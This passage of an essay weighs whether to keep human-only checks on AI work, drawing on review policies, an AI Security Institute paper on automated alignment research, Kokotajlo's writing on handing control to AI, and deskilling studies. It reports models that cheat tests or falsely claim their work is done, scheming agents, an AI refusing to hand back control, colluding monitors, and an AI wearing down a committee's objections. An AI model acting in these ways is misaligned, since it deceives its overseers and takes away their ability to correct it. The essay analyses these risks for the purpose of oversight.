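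ICML could impose a serious penalty because most of the reviewers it caught had papers of their own at stake. The penalty also affected co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. A company that pays its raters could withhold future work instead, which affects only the person responsible. Rewards are another option. ICML gave free registration to the top quarter of reviewers.

For 2026, ICLR instead lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it, and penalizes them for false claims or invented references. It uses text detectors only to decide which reviews people should examine. This rule is easier to enforce and holds people responsible for their reviews, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers form their own opinions, because a reviewer can adopt a model's opinion and disclose it.

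Workload may affect compliance as much as any penalty does. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, and reviewers wrote about five reviews each. Many who admitted to improper or doubtful AI use blamed the workload or lack of time, and 76% of reviewers who used AI said it saved them time. An organisation that bans AI has to give people the time that AI would have saved them. This is feasible for a spot audit of 150 answers, but requiring people to read everything unaided makes cheating more likely.

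## Whether to keep human-only checks as AI grows more capable

Most of the evidence on unaided people comes from comparisons with models about as capable as they are. In the study by Shi and colleagues, for example, people were only slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet. When people and a model are that close, each makes many errors that the other can correct. Better models make fewer errors, and the errors they no longer make may be mostly ones that people would have caught.

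Suppose a company uses a model that makes 100 errors in a large batch of work, and an unaided expert would spot 60 of them. A newer model makes only 5 of those 60 errors, but 30 of the other 40. The expert's catch rate falls from 60% to 14% (5 of 35), even though the expert is as skilled as before. The work has improved, since 30 errors now get through instead of 40, but the company pays as much to remove 5 errors as it once paid to remove 60.

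If only the number of errors mattered, the company would eventually do better to spend the money elsewhere. The arguments for keeping the expert are that the remaining 5 errors may be ones no machine would catch, and that people may lose something important if they stop doing such work.

### How separate people are from the models

Models from different companies share much of their training text and methods, whereas human experts learn from teachers, colleagues and years of practice. Among checks that can examine almost anything, an unaided person is therefore probably the most independent of how developers train models. Fixed-rule tools are even more independent, but they can't check as wide a range of things.

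However, even a person who has copied nothing from a model may share its misconceptions and miss its mistakes. Models learn human misconceptions from human text, and developers then reward them for answers that human raters approve of. Mistakes that got past many raters during training will probably get past the next person too.

### Mistakes that survive training

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published a detailed version of this objection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research.

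Under this plan, each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research each time, until their role is like that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

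Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the first agent is honest and nobody sabotages the research, because the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody has noticed.

The danger lies in tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. People are good at recognising a bus in a photograph, even without precise criteria, but judging what an experiment shows about a future model is much harder. Researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over.

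Whole fields have gotten such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually showed they were wrong, but in alignment research, a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research would be harder to find:

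- *Optimisation pressure*: developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers miss.
- *Alien mistakes*: agents make errors that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it.
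- *Correlated research*: agents share weights, training methods and data, so many of their papers can be wrong for the same reason.
- *Volume*: agents write so much that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between papers become harder to spot.
- *Arguments that people can't follow*: a solution for a superhuman system might depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both are older models, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures don't show that reviewers miss them. The rest of their case is argument, with no experiment that tracks how often reviewers catch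 errors from one generation of models to the next.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it cites is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose a safety team starts by giving scheming a 50% chance, and each paper taken alone halves the odds. If the papers are independent, all ten together reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers say nothing about scheming. The chance of scheming is then

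0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about fifty times the first estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 5%, but a single paper that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 2.6%, even if it was no stronger than the others.

The team may not know what the papers have in common, and human reviewers with the same biases add further correlation. The pattern of correlation can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. An agent could pick a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but then the team has to trust the agent's choice.

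### Why the argument cuts both ways

The paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives reason to doubt that human approval will keep AI safe. They consider better training for judges, clearer interfaces and structured debate between experts, and conclude that these are likely to be insufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. A company that cites human reviewers' approval of its agents' research may be citing the same signal it trained the agents to satisfy.

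But the paper also gives reasons not to replace people. The agents that would replace them learned from the same flawed human judgments and are more alike than human researchers are. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make the agents reliable. A developer could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or could divide a hard judgment into easier ones that people can check. The first approach has no good test, because nobody can grade the hard task. The second still needs people to make many of the smaller judgments, and nobody has a satisfactory method for combining those judgments when their uncertainties are correlated.

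The argument is weaker against checks in which people write something before they see the agent's work, such as a prediction of an experiment's result or a list of ways a safety case could fail. Training can teach an agent what reviewers approve of when they read finished work, but it has less influence on what they write beforehand.

Choosing the measure of success is another good task for unaided people. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric invented by agents will spread to all the research that optimises for it. People who choose metrics unaided will still have human biases, but they will not be judging AI output that training has fitted to those biases. No experiment has yet tested how much working unaided helps.

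### Handing over control

The debate about human checks is part of a larger one about how much control to give AI. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over *trust* from handing over *decisions*. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do great harm if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when AI systems make the choices in practice, even if a person formally approves each one.

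Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. One reader replied to the post with a less visible case, in which a president makes every decision but relies on an AI's briefings.

Kokotajlo expects, though not confidently, that powerful people will trust AI too early but wait too long to let it make decisions. In this view, they may keep a "human in the loop" long after the human mostly gets in the way, leaving problems unsolved that AI could solve. This counts more against requiring a person to approve every action, which causes delay, than against unaided audits of a random sample. Such audits don't hold up any decision, and they provide evidence on whether the AI deserves trust.

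### Being able to take control back

A government that has handed decisions to AI may later want to take them back. It might conclude that the handover was a mistake or that the public never agreed to it. The AI might have finished a limited job, or might report that it can't be trusted under new conditions. In each case, people have to be able to govern without the AI.

Keeping the old institutions is not enough to preserve human competence. If a committee has spent ten years commenting on an AI's proposals, its members have practised judging plans but not making them or carrying them out. If the AI performs well, nothing will reveal this loss of skill, and spending money to maintain it will look wasteful.

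The argument for keeping people practised at governing without AI depends on the AI being either cooperative or still weak enough to stop. A misaligned AI powerful enough to resist may refuse to give control back, in which case a well-practised committee would achieve little. A weaker objection is that societies drop obsolete skills all the time, and few people would pay to keep a large population trained in hand weaving in case the looms fail. But governing without AI requires far fewer people, and losing control of a government matters more than a shortage of cloth.

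Another argument for human control is that people may have a right to make decisions about their own society even if a machine would make better ones. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and obey every instruction, but still have a different attitude to risk and take the charity in a direction the board doesn't want.

Some people reply that groups often lose power without anything going wrong. The industrial revolution, for example, reduced aristocrats' influence without necessarily making their lives worse. But that influence went largely to other people with their own claim to a say, and it is disputed whether AI systems have such a claim. People's right to decide is a reason for unaided work only where an AI's help might replace their own views with the AI's.

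### What happens to unaided skill

A human-only check needs people who can still do the work alone. The best-known evidence that routine AI use may weaken this ability is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video.

A study covered 19 doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the tool arrived. In the three months afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points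 (95% range 1.6 to 10.5).

Detection fell at all four centres, though The Hospitalist reports that the size of the drop varied greatly. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports that after the tool arrived, procedures were randomly assigned to use it or not. This makes it less likely that doctors kept the harder patients for the procedures without AI. But the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The review found no direct evidence of skill loss in any other study and treats this one as an early signal.

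The doctors may also have lost attention more than skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over thousands of procedures. Scientific American reports that the researchers think constant exposure to such tools can make doctors "less motivated, less focused". This matters for human-only checks because an expert who has only become less attentive might recover quickly in a supervised room with no AI, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining.

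A loss of this size would make an audit less informative but still useful. If an auditor's catch rate fell by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, a clean audit of 150 items would show that the error rate is below about 4.1%, instead of 3.3%. The effect of ten years of AI use could be much larger, and nobody has measured it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. Those are the hardest moments to handle, and the operator is out of practice when they come. Operators may therefore need more training as the machine becomes more reliable, because they take over less often.

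Bainbridge also saw a problem that supports the other side. A company that uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people can't expect a person to check whether each decision is right.

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, by practising on a simulator. Organisations that check AI could do the same. If AI doubles the number of cases an expert can review in a day, working unaided one day in ten reduces the total by only 5%. Doctors should practise on recorded examinations, because a patient shouldn't get a worse examination so that a doctor can maintain a skill.

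Regular unaided work also produces a record of people's skill. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people will know if they begin to lose their agency. A similar test each year, taken without AI and with known answers, would at least show whether they are losing their skill. Without such a record, an organisation whose experts catch fewer errors can't tell whether the AI has improved or the experts have got worse.

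### Competitors who skip the check

Human checks take time and money, so a company that drops them can sell its product earlier and more cheaply. If a company runs a two-week human red-team exercise before each of six releases a year, its customers wait a total of twelve weeks longer than those of a rival that skips the exercise. The rival can also spend some of the money it saves on persuading lawmakers that the check is unnecessary.

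Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, opposes what he calls the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably displace people from running society. He argues that its adherents have overestimated the speed of the change, because they would have predicted far more joblessness by now (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). But he concedes that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

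This pressure is strongest on checks that delay a release or an action. A rival would gain almost no advantage by skipping an audit that costs $3,000 and runs alongside normal work. A rule that binds all competitors removes much of the incentive to skip the slower checks. The rule would need good enforcement, since a company could gain by secretly letting its reviewers use AI.

### Persuading the judges

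Under a human-only rule, the AI can't advise the person who judges it, but it may still have written the work being judged. If the AI wrote a persuasive safety case, for example, that document can sway a reviewer who has no AI help.

Kokotajlo describes a more advanced form of the problem in a fictional scenario set in July 2028. A human committee formally controls an army of superintelligent systems. Whenever the members object to a plan, the AI patiently explains why they are wrong and they agree, until eventually they stop objecting. In the story, the AI may well be right each time, but an outside observer couldn't tell whether the committee was yielding to good arguments or to clever rhetoric.

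An organisation could test its own committee with cases that have known answers. Suppose the members wrongly object to 30 good decisions and rightly object to 10 bad ones. The AI then gives explanations defending all 40 decisions, and the members withdraw 27 of the mistaken objections. If they also withdraw 9 of the 10 correct ones, the explanations are equally persuasive whether they are right or wrong, and the committee should not hear them. If they withdraw only 1 of the 10, the explanations are helping. The test can't cover a future AI that argues better, so the organisation should repeat it with each new model.

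### False assurance and blame

A check that catches almost nothing can be worse than no check. Suppose a human reviewer catches 5% of an AI's errors, and the company feels safe enough to let the AI take twice as many actions. Uncaught errors then rise by 90%. Customers and regulators may also relax, because "reviewed by a human" sounds like protection.

The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and its makers. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case and no real power to refuse is in this position.

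Neither problem justifies abolishing checks that work. Companies can publish the reviewers' measured catch rate alongside the claim that people reviewed the product. If a company won't measure it, outsiders should give the claim little weight. Reviewers also need enough time and authority to be fairly held accountable.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel among AI companies in November 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said publicly of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in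 many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Executives at other AI companies objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any sacrifice of "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes an AI that governs society, but distinguished it from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

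Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

Governments then joined in. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham of Britain said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

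- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, which had briefed Burnham on the risks, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

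Amodei, Altman and Burnham all want people to remain in control, so the two sides differ less than the headlines suggest. Their quarrel was almost entirely about control over AI rather than people's ability to notice its mistakes. The first and third guardrails depend on someone noticing when AI goes wrong. Burnham's announcement doesn't settle whether that person, or the independent expert, may ask another AI. The Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could include a rule on unaided work.

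Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it leaves out tasks where the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a disaster, such as assessing whether the next AI model is safe. People don't have to check each turn a self-driving car makes, because its mistakes will show up in crash statistics. Amodei seems to recognise the difference, since he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build more powerful AI.

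### Three positions

People who accept most of these arguments can still disagree about what to do:

| Position | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human-only checks permanently | People have a right to decide, and may need to take control back | The checks may catch nothing and still reassure everyone |
| Keep them until measured catch rates fall too low | Money should go to the checks that prevent the most harm | Nobody can plant a kind of error that no one has recognised |
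| Replace them with diverse machine checks | Machines are cheaper and faster, and may catch errors that people can't | Machines may share errors that their own scores can't reveal |

Under the second position, an organisation has to decide what counts as too low, and the answer depends on the stakes. Let u be the share of cases with an error that every machine check misses, c the share of those errors that people catch, L the average loss from an uncaught error, and k the cost of a human check per case, including the cost of good work wrongly rejected. Checking every case pays for itself if

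c > k / (uL)

If a human check costs $25 and machines miss an error in 1% of cases, the check is worth its cost when people catch more than 25% of the missed errors, assuming each costs $10,000. If each costs $1 million, people need to catch only 0.25%. If the machines improve until they miss an error in only 0.1% of cases, both thresholds rise tenfold. Checking for $10,000 errors would then not be worth the cost even if people caught every one, but checking for $1 million errors would still be worth it if people caught more than 2.5%. So an organisation could reasonably drop human checks on refunds and keep them on decisions that could kill people, even if people are equally bad at both.

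Auditing a sample takes far less work than checking every case, but it also fails if people catch too few errors. If an auditor who catches 5% of errors checks 150 items and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 40%.

Measuring c is difficult because the errors that matter most are ones nobody has recognised. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research projects that could help. An AI could hide errors in a set of research papers for a team to find. Non-specialists could judge work that specialists can grade reliably, as a small-scale model of people judging a more capable AI. The researchers would let the people doing the checking use AI, but an organisation could also run the same tests with an unaided group. It should set the threshold before seeing the results, so that a manager who wants to cut the check can't choose a higher one afterwards.

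The third position is reasonable where mistakes soon become apparent and each one does limited harm. An organisation can then compare the machines' verdicts with what happened, and may not need unaided people. Afrin and Shihab proved that where no such results exist, only something outside the panel can reveal the errors its members share. Kokotajlo argues that people hand over trust even when they rely on diverse models that monitor one another, because people would be helpless if all the models colluded.

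The second position therefore seems right for most checks meant to catch errors. The first is more convincing for choices about values, and for maintaining the skills of a small group of people. None of the three works well for the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where people catch few errors, the machines make many of the same errors as each other, and the first real test could be catastrophic.

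In such a case, a developer could keep the check and slow down the AI instead. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Burnham's announcement. They want to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". If people can check a system only while it is not too far ahead of them, measured catch rates would be one way to set that limit.
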